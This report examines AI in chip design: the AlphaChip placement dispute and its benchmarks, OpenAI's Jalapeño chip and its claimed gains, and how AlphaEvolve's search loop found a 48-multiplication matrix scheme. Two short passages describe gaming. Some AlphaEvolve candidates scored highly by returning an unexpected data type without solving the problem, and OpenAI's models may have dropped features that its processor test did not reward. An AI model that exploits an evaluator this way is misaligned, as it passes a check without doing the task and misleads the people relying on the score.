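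The San Diego group still used half as many graphics processors and collectors as Google. They argue that this slows training without making the layouts worse, because the program learns from batches of the same size. A check on Google's public block, a version of the open-source processor core Ariane, supports them. The best proxy cost in Google's own repository is 0.787, where lower is better, and the San Diego group got 0.761 from the same program, which suggests that they were running it properly.

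The new tests support the complaint about pre-training. On BlackParrot, a larger open processor, the pre-trained model's layouts used less wire than those from AlphaChip trained from scratch, by 31 per cent in the 45-nanometre version and 22 per cent in the 7-nanometre version. Pre-training made much less difference on the smaller Ariane design, where AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good layout with it as without it.

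### Results of the updated tests

Cheng and colleagues also improved the annealing program that they compare with AlphaChip. The new version runs 80 searches at once. Nine times during the run, it copies the best eight layouts over all the others, so that the searches continue from the most promising positions. It uses a quarter as many computing threads as their 2023 version and finds layouts that are about as good or better.

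They tested three designs, each in three technologies. Ariane has 133 macros of identical size. BlackParrot has 220 macros in six sizes, and MemPool Group has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. The human layouts came from experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and San Diego. For each layout, a commercial tool placed the cells, drew all the wires and measured the finished design. These are the results for the 7-nanometre versions, with the timing violations in each design added up in nanoseconds:

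| Design and measure | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | Cadence | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, wire (m) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Ariane, timing violations | 105 | 141 | 146 | 82 |
| BlackParrot, wire (m) | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| BlackParrot, timing violations | 1,449 | 425 | 240 | 357 |
| MemPool Group, wire (m) | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| MemPool Group, timing violations | 629 | 941 | 225 | 193 |

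Cadence's tool used the least wire in eight of the nine cases across the three technologies. Cheng and colleagues count human experts ahead of AlphaChip in five of the six cases for the two larger designs.

Simulated annealing has a weaker lead. It used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but the two methods were about even on timing. AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in five of the nine cases according to the published results, although the paper's text gives the number as six.

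The difference in processor time is much larger. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology, Cheng and colleagues put AlphaChip's fine-tuning at about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Annealing took about 900 and Cadence's tool fewer than three. These figures leave out AlphaChip's pre-training, which Google had already done.

Google has said it uses AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros. To test this scale, the San Diego group joined four copies of Google's public Ariane block into a design with 532 macros. AlphaChip could not learn to lay it out from scratch. With Google's pre-trained model it succeeded after 189 hours, but annealing took 10 hours and produced a layout that needed 12 per cent less wire by the half-perimeter estimate. The public files lack the timing data needed to finish the layout, so there are no final measurements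 for this design.

Most of the study's results come from a single run, which is a weakness because AlphaChip's results vary even with identical settings. In one run on Ariane it learned normally, and in another with the same settings it failed to learn at all. Cheng and colleagues did run AlphaChip nine times and annealing ten times on the 7-nanometre Ariane. On average, annealing used 11 per cent less wire and had smaller timing violations. But AlphaChip was trained from scratch in these runs, so they don't show how much the pre-trained version varies.

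The study also tests the method as published in 2021. Google now recommends DREAMPlace, a newer program, for placing the standard cells, but the San Diego group left it out of their main comparison because they wanted to judge the original claims. After a reviewer asked them to try it, they put results for three designs online but not in the journal paper. The paper's tables therefore don't show how good Google's current version is.

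### Commercial software and borrowed starting positions

Goldie and colleagues consider it unfair to compare AlphaChip with Cadence's tool because, they say, the tool is secret, came out years after their own work and might have borrowed from that work. Cheng and colleagues answer that Cadence has included the tool in its software since 2019. They ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions on the 7-nanometre Ariane and got similar results. The 2019 version, which came out before Google's preprint, used 13 per cent less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip, though its timing was somewhat worse.

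Google also ran its own blind comparison, on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had produced which layout. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4, and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1, and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout more often than the human designers did.

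This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, because the blocks were real and the judges did not know whose layouts they were ranking. However, Goldie and colleagues do not name the tools or describe their configuration. They say that standard software licences forbid public comparisons, but the San Diego group published its results and scripts with Cadence's permission, so the licences do not always prevent publication.

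Another objection was that AlphaChip had help from commercial software. Before AlphaChip starts, the program that groups standard cells can use rough positions from an earlier design step, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. In the 2023 tests, these positions improved important measures by 7 to 10 per cent, and Markov concluded that Google's results depended on an undisclosed input. Goldie and colleagues replied that they had removed the step on a TPU block and the results were no worse.

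The updated tests support Google on this point. Cheng and colleagues ran the grouping program with real starting positions, with several meaningless ones, and with none. The finished layouts were very similar, and the real positions led to slightly more wire than the others. The test covered only one design and used AlphaChip trained from scratch, but it greatly weakens the objection.

### The gap between the score and the finished chip

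AlphaChip searches for layouts with a low proxy cost, while engineers want good power, performance and area. The method works only to the extent that a low proxy cost predicts good final results. To measure how well it does, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with fairly low proxy costs, and finished each one with commercial software. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the proxy cost and each final measure, which shows how often the two agree on which layout in a pair is better, across every pair. It equals 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never do.

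The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power, and only 0.09 for total timing violations. If there are no ties, the layout with the lower proxy cost has less wire in about 70 pairs out of 100, but better timing in only about 55, close to the 50 expected by chance. This is unsurprising, since the formula doesn't measure timing directly.

A layout's proxy cost can be a poor guide to the quality of the finished design. On the 7-nanometre MemPool Group, AlphaChip's layout had a proxy cost of 1.06, far better than the human expert's 1.61. But in the finished design, the human layout used 10 per cent less wire and had less than a third of the timing violations.

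Goldie and colleagues had already responded to a similar result from the 2023 tests. They pointed out that most of the correlations were positive, and that language models also learn from a loose proxy, predicting the next word. They also objected that the San Diego group had looked only at layouts with low proxy costs. This objection is statistically fair, because a score may separate bad layouts from good ones even if it cannot rank the good ones. But a layout program has to choose among good layouts towards the end of its search, and the proxy cost seems to give little guidance on timing at that stage.

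The same gap weakens part of the case for simulated annealing. The annealing program minimises the same proxy cost, so its many wins on that measure show that it searches well, but only the finished layouts can show whether it makes better chips. The gap also casts doubt on Google's early timing results. In the nine repeated runs on Ariane, total timing violations averaged 160 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 88. With so much variation, a better timing figure on a single block could easily be luck, and Google's 2020 comparison had only five blocks.

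### The journal and the lawsuit

The dispute has also involved a court and *Nature*, the journal that published the 2021 paper. Alongside the paper, *Nature* ran a commentary urging others to replicate the results. Its author later retracted it, citing, by Markov's account, the obstacles to replication and the outcome of the attempts. In September 2023, the journal added a note to the paper saying that its performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating.

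A year later, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter in which an editor said the journal chose an addendum because there was "little that actually needs correcting". They take this as full vindication. In a 2024 article, Markov says that the addendum repeats old arguments and that its one new result, on another private TPU block, supports no firm conclusion. The editors' decision is evidence that they found no serious error in the paper, but it doesn't show how AlphaChip compares with methods the paper left out.

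Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the researchers behind *Stronger Baselines*, in 2022, and he sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower protection law. His filings allege fraud in the AlphaChip research. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct, and they quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The case is about his dismissal, and neither the allegation nor the denial is evidence of how good the layouts are.

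Outsiders still cannot repeat the original experiments in full. Google has released the learning code and a pre-trained model, but not the TPU blocks behind its main results, and it provides two components only as compiled programs, without source code. Google says a second team there replicated the work before the release. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful replication by outsiders. Several outside researchers have reproduced the Cheng group's annealing results.

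### Better, used, or useful to AI

Three claims are easy to confuse in this dispute: that AlphaChip outperforms rival methods, that Google uses it to make chips, and that it has sped up AI progress.

On the public designs, Cadence's tool and human experts usually produce better layouts than the published version of AlphaChip, and simulated annealing does at least as well with a small fraction of the computation. AlphaChip may still do better than these methods on TPU blocks, which resemble the blocks it trained on, and Google's blind study provides some evidence that it does. To settle the question, Google could release a few older TPU blocks with the sensitive details removed. Independent engineers could then run the current AlphaChip, well-tuned annealing and the latest commercial tools on them several times each and compare the finished layouts. New designs would be better still, since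 nobody could suspect that AlphaChip had already trained on them.

It is much easier to believe that Google uses AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues give dates and layout counts for named chips, and nobody has produced evidence against them. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU is worth billions of dollars and that its engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip. Their reply is convincing, but another tool might still have done better. An outside auditor with access to the design records could confirm how many layouts reached the final chips, what share of each chip they covered, and which alternatives the engineers rejected.

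Whether AlphaChip has sped up AI is the hardest question to answer, because it depends on what Google would have done without it. AlphaChip could speed up AI by making chips more efficient or by getting them finished sooner. The 2020 results give some idea of the possible efficiency gain. The five AlphaChip layouts together used 3.8 per cent less power than the human ones, with most of the saving coming from a single block. On the other four blocks, the AlphaChip layouts ranged from using 4 per cent less power to using 2 per cent more.

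The claims about time vary more. The preprint reports cutting weeks of human work to less than six hours. Google's Hot Chips figures show a cut from weeks to a day, and Sequoia Capital, which invested in Ricursive, claims a cut from months to hours. Saving several weeks on one block gets the chip finished sooner only if the rest of the project was waiting for that block, and other teams may be working on other parts at the same time.

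AlphaChip's contribution to the speed of AI progress is unknown, and it could be close to zero even though chips with its layouts train some of Google's largest models. To measure it, Google would have to compare a whole TPU design with and without AlphaChip, and no such comparison is public. Google could give the same blocks to its engineers with the best other tools, then report the differences in the finished chip's performance per watt and in when the design was ready for the factory.

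## AI in the rest of chip design, and the delay before new chips add compute

Macro placement is only one step in designing a chip, and engineers now use AI in most of the others. The reported gains run from under 1 per cent to 56 per cent. Nearly all of them concern one part of a chip, and nearly all were reported by the team or company that made the improvement. A new chip takes three years or more to go from an idea to mass production, so even a large time saving at one stage may make its compute available only a few months sooner.

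### Choosing how a processor works

Before engineers write any RTL, architects decide how the processor should behave. For example, they choose a replacement policy for the cache, a small, fast memory for data the processor will probably need again soon. The policy picks what to discard when the cache is full. If it discards something the processor needs a moment later, the processor has to wait for slower memory.

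Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system called ArchAgent on top of AlphaEvolve and used it to search for better policies. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, ArchAgent took two days to find one that let the processor complete 5.3 per cent more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier policy on recordings of Google's multi-core workloads. On SPEC06, a set of single-core test programs that other researchers had already worked on extensively, ArchAgent took 18 days to gain 0.9 per cent.

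Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told the magazine that people still came up with the ideas and guided the language model, which worked out the details. The gap between the two results suggests that the tool finds much smaller improvements where people have already searched hard. Both results are the team's own scores on test workloads, and a manufactured chip might gain more or less.

Cache policies also matter more to ordinary processors than to AI chips. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) point out in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the cores of most AI accelerators have no such cache. Software decides what their fast memory holds, so they have no replacement policy to improve.

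### Writing and rewriting the logic

The 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve describes how the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPUs at the RTL stage. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. The paper also reports that synthesis software later in the process independently found the same saving, so Google would have had this improvement anyway.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind went further, calling AlphaEvolve a regular tool for improving TPU designs. DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that a counterintuitive circuit AlphaEvolve had proposed was now part of the silicon for the next generation of TPUs. The announcement doesn't identify the circuit or give any figures for power, area or speed, so outsiders cannot tell how much it improves the chip.

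OpenAI worked with the chip company AMD and reports that its model improved the PPA of parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14 per cent, although those parts were already heavily optimised. The model rewrote the RTL, then used Synopsys software to check that each block still behaved the same way and to estimate its PPA. AMD has put some of these changes into a design it has already sent for manufacturing. AMD also confirmed gains of less than 10 per cent in important blocks of a future CPU.

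AMD's decision to build the circuits is better evidence than a developer's word alone, because AMD bears the cost of any mistake. But "up to 14 per cent" describes the best result, and Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* warns against reading it as a 14 per cent gain in the whole processor's performance. OpenAI also describes the work as about a year of progress in under five months, but doesn't explain how it made that comparison.

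Nvidia trains specialised models on its own RTL code, documentation and engineering records, which outside software companies cannot see. Tom's Hardware reports that these systems automate work that hardware engineers used to do, but gives no measurements of time saved or improvement in the chips. Nvidia distinguishes this kind of automation from autonomous chip design.

Some start-ups have gone further by asking AI to produce a whole design. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then generated and verified the logic and wrote the firmware in under two weeks. When Tom's Hardware reported on Redwood, the company had not sent the design to be manufactured. It was running on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other designs. Architect Labs projected that Redwood, if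 made with a Samsung manufacturing process, would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer. Engineers can use an FPGA to check that the logic works, but not to measure the finished chip's power use or speed.

Another company, Verkor, used an AI agent to design a complete processor core. In its summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, daily.dev compares the core's speed with that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. Verkor has tested the core only in simulation. Its team says the agent can get lost in debugging problems that a human engineer would avoid, and that a production-ready design would still need five to ten experts.

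A further difficulty is that a design can score well on a test without being practical to use or make. OpenAI asked five of its models to make two small open-source processors complete more instructions per second, first by improving the existing RTL and then by designing a new core from written requirements. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, scored highest on both processors. All five models did better when they started from the requirements, but OpenAI suggests this may be partly because they could leave out features the test didn't reward, such as performance counters. A design could also grow to 16 times the original area before it lost its score, so a chip company that set the same limit could end up with a fast core it couldn't afford to make.

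### Tuning the physical design

Chip design software companies added machine learning to their products before language models became useful to engineers. These tools take a finished logic design and a set of targets, try many ways of placing and routing the design, and use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Engineers still set the limits, run the individual programs and interpret the output.

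DSO.ai, from Synopsys, is one of the best-known AI tools for chip design. Customers had used it in more than 100 production tape-outs by the time Tom's Hardware described it, and Synopsys reported that it more than tripled productivity and cut power by up to 25 per cent. The number of tape-outs is good evidence that customers find the tool useful. The power figure is harder to interpret, because it depends on how well engineers had tuned the design beforehand and is a maximum, not a typical result. Chipmakers have used such tools since the early 2020s, so the pace of hardware improvement since then already includes their effect. The tools will increase that pace only if they keep getting better or more companies adopt them.

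Igor Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, is more positive about some less glamorous uses of AI. Engineers sometimes describe the metal grid that carries power across a chip in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn the description into precise instructions. Markov says AI has cut this work from a couple of days to a couple of hours, although people still need to check the result. He is most hopeful about agents that manage the whole design process, for example by recognising that a long run will fail and stopping it early.

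### Jalapeño's nine months

Jalapeño is the best-documented case of language models helping to design a chip that now exists. It is an inference chip, which runs trained models but does not train new ones. OpenAI (2026) and its partner Broadcom unveiled it in June and said they had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believed was a record for an advanced high-performance chip.

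The nine months began with the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's August presentation. By the time the RTL work started, OpenAI had already hired a team and worked out an architecture. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after hiring began. The June announcement also used the phrase "from design to production in nine months", but at the end of that period OpenAI had only a finished design, and the first chips arrived in May 2026.

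The models worked mainly on code. Engineers wrote parts of the chip in XLS, an open-source system originally developed by Google for describing hardware in something close to an ordinary programming language. XLS then translates that code into Verilog, a standard language for RTL. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) explains that this suited language models well because engineers could ask a model to analyse or change part of the design and then test the result. The shorter cycle let the team keep making major changes until the day it froze the RTL.

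People chose the architecture, and a team that averaged fewer than 100 people guided the models. Broadcom did most of the physical design. OpenAI used conventional software for the final checks before tape-out. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that there was no real alternative.

Ho puts the usual time at 18 months to two years, so Jalapeño took about half as long or less. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from AI, because no one designed the same chip without AI for comparison. Ho also credits a very talented team, and he says the project avoided difficult new technologies such as stacking chips. Broadcom has done this kind of work for other large customers, and TechCentral notes that companies like Broadcom supply designs and services that are difficult to reproduce in-house. In its announcement, OpenAI credits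 its models with accelerating "parts" of the process, and also mentions Broadcom's expertise and the close work between its own hardware and software teams.

By August, a revised version with about 25 per cent better performance per watt was already in the factory. Tom's Hardware suggests that a gain this large may point to oversights in the original design, though it could not say whether people or AI had made them. The project may therefore have done some work after tape-out that a slower one might have finished before.

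AI will probably help more with later chips, because the models improved during the Jalapeño project. OpenAI began the project with o3-mini, a small model that was far behind the best systems by the time the chip came back from the factory. Infobae reports that the models OpenAI used late in the project could work directly in Verilog and came close to operating some design tools on their own. Ho would not promise another nine-month design, but he expects projects to go faster than they would without AI.

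### What Jalapeño's percentages measure

At Hot Chips, OpenAI gave five figures for the improvements its models had made. Three are for small arithmetic circuits: a multiplier, a dot-product block (which multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results) and an accumulator (which keeps a running total). BF16, FP4 and FP32 are number formats that use 16, 4 and 32 bits. The other two figures are for much larger parts of the chip: the matrix unit, which does matrix multiplication, and the SIMD or vector unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once.

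| Part | Reported gain | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | 56% | PPA, with no single quantity named |
| FP4 dot-product block | 21% | PPA, with no single quantity named |
| FP32 accumulator | 10% | PPA, with no single quantity named |
| Matrix unit | 10% | Reduction in area |
| SIMD (vector) unit | 8% | Reduction in area |

The 56 per cent is the most striking figure and the hardest to interpret. A circuit's power, speed and area can all change by different amounts, so a single percentage for PPA needs a formula, and the published accounts give none. OpenAI's later account may offer a clue. It describes a redesigned multiplier that needed about 15 per cent less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. If the score was area multiplied by delay, the new circuit would score

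0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425

of the old value, an improvement of 57.5 per cent. This is close to 56, but OpenAI has not said that it used this formula or that the two multipliers are the same.

In its later account, OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 10 per cent in the matrix unit and 13 per cent in the vector unit. The figure given for the vector unit at Hot Chips was 8 per cent. The two vector-unit figures may measure different things, since standard cells are only part of a unit's area, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

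OpenAI compared the AI-assisted blocks with what it called a human baseline. Shan and colleagues describe the AI-assisted blocks as better in power and timing than "the initial blocks", which suggests that the baseline was the team's own earlier versions. OpenAI hasn't published those versions or said how long engineers had spent on them. If they were first drafts, another month of human work might have produced some of the same savings. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI did not give the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions behind the area figures. Those conditions affect how large a circuit has to be to run at a given speed.

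OpenAI says the chip's first laboratory tests proved these changes in silicon. That is strong evidence that the circuits work, but it doesn't confirm the size of the savings, because there is no version of Jalapeño with the human-designed circuits to compare it with.

The savings apply to individual logic blocks, so the effect on the whole chip must be smaller than the figures in the table. For example, if the matrix and vector units together filled 40 per cent of the chip, shrinking both by 10 per cent would free 4 per cent of its area. OpenAI could use that space for more arithmetic units, and it says the savings helped it fit more computing power into the chip on schedule.

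### From a finished design to a working chip

Müssig's *Google TPU* reports that at Hot Chips in 2023, Google divided the development of an AI chip into four stages lasting at least three years in total. The last column of the table below shows what happens if AI halves the length of the implementation stage, in which engineers turn the chosen concept into a complete design.

| Stage | Google's estimate (months) | Implementation halved (months) |
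|---|---|---|
| Concept | 6–12 | 6–12 |
| Implementation | 12 | 6 |
| Tape-out with the manufacturer | 6 | 6 |
| Start of mass production | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 36–42 | 30–36 |

The total falls by six months, or 14 to 17 per cent. If implementation took no time, the total would still be 24 to 30 months, about 30 per cent below the original. The last two stages take at least 18 months, and Müssig writes that they are hard to shorten and tend to get longer. A modern factory takes three to four months to turn a blank wafer, the silicon disc on which it makes chips, into a finished one. Packaging and testing follow.

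Savings in labour translate even less directly into savings in time. Suppose each of the 37 blocks in Google's AlphaChip comparison took human designers seven person-weeks, the middle of the company's estimate. That is 259 person-weeks in total, or about five years of work for one engineer, but 37 engineers working in parallel, one per block, would finish in seven weeks. Automating the whole job could therefore bring the tape-out forward by at most seven weeks, and would not bring it forward at all if engineers were still verifying the logic when the human-designed layouts were ready.

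Engineers can still use the time they save to work on another chip, or to try several versions of a design where they once had time for one. Fast layouts also let the people writing RTL find out sooner whether their logic will fit. The extra versions and earlier feedback could improve the chip even if the tape-out date stays the same.

Jalapeño fits this pattern. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output towards the end of the year. OpenAI began hiring in the middle of 2024, so the wait until the end of 2027 is about 42 months, which matches the upper end of Google's range. If the design had taken Ho's 18 to 24 months, with everything else unchanged, the total would have been 51 to 57 months. On that assumption, the fast design cut the wait by 18 to 26 per cent, and AI accounts for only part of that reduction.

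AI may also help after the chips come back from the factory. New hardware is often slow at first because nobody has written good software for it. OpenAI used its internal models to tune the programs for the Jalapeño chip. Infobae reports that in one test of the attention operation, a central part of a language model, performance rose from 0.31 per cent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 per cent in about 40 hours. OpenAI expects this to shorten the period between the first samples and wider production. The chips may then be ready for real work when they arrive, though manufacturing them still takes as long as before.

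A shorter design process has a lasting effect on the pace of chip improvement only if companies also release better chips more often. Suppose each year's chips do 40 per cent more work per watt than the previous year's. Releasing every new chip six months earlier would make the latest chip at any given date about 18 per cent more efficient (√1.4 ≈ 1.18), but efficiency would still improve by 40 per cent a year.

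Ho doubts that OpenAI will design chips back to back at Jalapeño's pace. He says the underlying technologies will not be ready, and that a chip only 2 per cent better than the last would not justify replacing a fleet.

### Memory, factories and electricity

A shortage of parts may delay even a finished chip. Like other large AI chips, Jalapeño needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have sold all the HBM they can make through 2027, and that the head of SK hynix expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory of the same capacity, so factories cannot easily switch to making more of it.

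Jalapeño uses six stacks of this memory and a TSMC manufacturing process similar to those used for Nvidia's latest chips, so it depends on the same limited supplies of wafers, memory and packaging. Designing chips faster may therefore change whose chips get made without increasing the total much. OpenAI benefits if it gets cheaper or better chips, but other companies cannot buy the memory that goes into them.

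Data centres then need electricity. Shan and colleagues say that power limits OpenAI's computing capacity more than money or floor space does. Connecting a large site to the grid can take longer than building it, and some companies have installed their own gas turbines to avoid the wait. If a data centre is already using all the power available to it, a new chip adds compute only if it does more work per watt than the chip it replaces.

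The best argument for the hardware route is that a better design can get more compute from the same wafers and electricity, so AI could raise total compute without new factories or power stations. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak throughput, on three publicly available models. On these figures, a data centre that switched entirely from those Nvidia systems to Jalapeño could do at least 50% more work with the same power.

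The figures come from OpenAI, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its laboratory. Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1, one of the three models, falls from 1.7 to 1.5 times if the Nvidia system uses multi-token prediction, a common technique for producing several words or word fragments at once. Shan and colleagues also compared Jalapeño with early published results for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Jalapeño still did more work per megawatt, but about the same amount per dollar.

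Little of this advantage can come from the circuits that AI redesigned. Making the matrix and vector units about a tenth smaller would not by itself make a chip 1.5 times as efficient. OpenAI attributes the gain mainly to its engineers' architecture, which moves less data. Jalapeño also has newer memory than the chips in OpenAI's comparison. AI may have helped the engineers explore that architecture, but the published figures don't separate its contribution from theirs.

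A chip that saves power may also do little to relieve a shortage of memory. On DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's results work out at about 13,700 tokens (words or word fragments) a second for each Jalapeño and 16,500 for each GB300. Jalapeño has 232 gigabytes of HBM and the GB300 has 288, so they process about 59 and 57 tokens a second per gigabyte. On Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three models, the GB300 is slightly ahead on this measure. Jalapeño's lead is much larger when users need very fast responses. But at peak throughput, switching to Jalapeño would help a company a great deal if it were short of electricity and almost not at all if it were short of memory.

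Jalapeño will affect training only indirectly. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, TechInsights expects OpenAI to keep using Nvidia's chips to train its models, and Ho told Axios that the company would need compute from several suppliers. If Jalapeño takes over some of the work of answering users, it could free other chips for training and experiments. How much this speeds up research depends on whether OpenAI uses the freed chips for research or to serve more customers.

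## How AlphaEvolve finds algorithms, and what its matrix multiplication results are worth

A better algorithm, unlike a new chip, can save compute as soon as engineers install it. AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in a large AI model. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for a method from 1969. The result is correct, but there is no public evidence that it has made any AI model cheaper to train.

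### The search loop

Besides supplying the starting program and the evaluator, the user marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The program can be very crude, as long as it runs. The 2025 paper by Google DeepMind describes a loop that works roughly like this:

1. The system picks a parent from its store of past programs, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions, sometimes with equations or research papers as background.
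3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit, which lists passages to find in the parent's code and the new text to put in their place.
4. The system makes the edit, producing a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
6. If the child is promising, it enters the store with its scores and may later become a parent.

The paper illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. The classifier trained by the parent program labels 86.2 per cent of images correctly. The language model suggests a larger network and a different training rule, and explains why they might help. The evaluator then trains the new network and measures its accuracy, so the edit can be kept even if the explanation is wrong.

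If the system always chose the highest-scoring parent, it would soon be making small changes to a single idea, so the store keeps some variety. It borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and the other lets populations develop largely apart. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the kinds can depend on properties such as a program's length and complexity.

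In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones. Testing a program can take far more computing than writing it, since Google DeepMind considers it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Users can reduce wasted computing by setting easy tests first and running the hard ones only on programs that pass.

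Three earlier DeepMind systems led up to this design. AlphaTensor, from 2022, searched only for ways to multiply matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that AlphaTensor treated the search as a game in which each move was one multiplication and the aim was to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaDev used similar methods in 2023 to find faster sorting routines. FunSearch, also from 2023, used a language model, but it could change only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of suggestions.

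### What people must supply

Besides the starting program and the evaluator, users write a description of the problem in ordinary language. This setup can be hard to get right. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that some candidates got a high score without solving the problem by returning an unexpected type of data. A full search can take thousands of calls to a language model over several days, so the researchers added a trial run and an assistant that looks for known loopholes before the search begins.

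Users also have to choose what the program should do. One problem in the study is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping, in spaces with many dimensions. AlphaEvolve did better when experts asked it for a program that searches for arrangements of balls within a time limit than when they asked for an arrangement directly. Each new search program starts from the best arrangement found so far. Google DeepMind found that the early programs in such a series were good at making large gains from a poor start, and the later ones at making fine adjustments.

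The matrix multiplication results came from the same approach. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searched for the 48 multiplications, rather than writing them down itself.

### Multiplying with fewer multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two 2×2 matrices *A* and *B*, the ordinary method combines each row of *A* with each column of *B*. The top right entry of the result, for example, is *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method takes eight in total.

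In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his seven products:

- *p*₁ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂)
- *p*₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂
- *p*₃ = (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂)*b*₁₁
- *p*₄ = (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂)
- *p*₅ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂)
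- *p*₆ = *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁)
- *p*₇ = (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂)

The four entries of the result are then sums and differences of these products:

- top left: *p*₅ + *p*₄ − *p*₂ + *p*₆
- top right: *p*₁ + *p*₂
- bottom left: *p*₃ + *p*₆
- bottom right: *p*₅ + *p*₇ + *p*₁ − *p*₃

Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The ordinary method gives 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 for the top right entry. In Strassen's method, *p*₁ is 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 and *p*₂ is (1 + 2) × 8 = 24, which also add up to 22. This entry still takes two products, but each is also used in another entry, and this reuse cuts the total from eight multiplications to seven.

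Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions, while the ordinary method needs four. For single numbers, this extra work outweighs the benefit of saving one multiplication. But Strassen's formulas also work if each *a* and *b* is itself a matrix, because they never swap the order of a product. A large matrix can be cut into four blocks, which the formulas treat as single entries. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them, so avoiding one block multiplication is worth 14 more additions and subtractions.

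Each block multiplication can use the same trick on smaller blocks. For a matrix of side *n* = 2^*k*, this gives *k* levels and 7^*k* multiplications of single numbers. Since *k* = log₂*n*, the total is

7^(log₂*n*) = *n*^(log₂7) ≈ *n*^2.807,

compared with *n*³ for the ordinary method. For a 4×4 matrix, two levels take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's scheme does the 4×4 case in 48, so a matrix of side *n* = 4^*k* takes 48^*k* multiplications, or

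48^(log₄*n*) = *n*^(log₄48) ≈ *n*^2.792.

One level of the new scheme saves one multiplication in 49, about 2 per cent. The saving grows with each level, because every one of the 48 products is smaller work too:

| Side of matrix | Levels of the 4×4 scheme | Ordinary method | Strassen | 48-multiplication scheme | Saving against Strassen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 49 | 48 | 2.0% |
| 16 | 2 | 4,096 | 2,401 | 2,304 | 4.0% |
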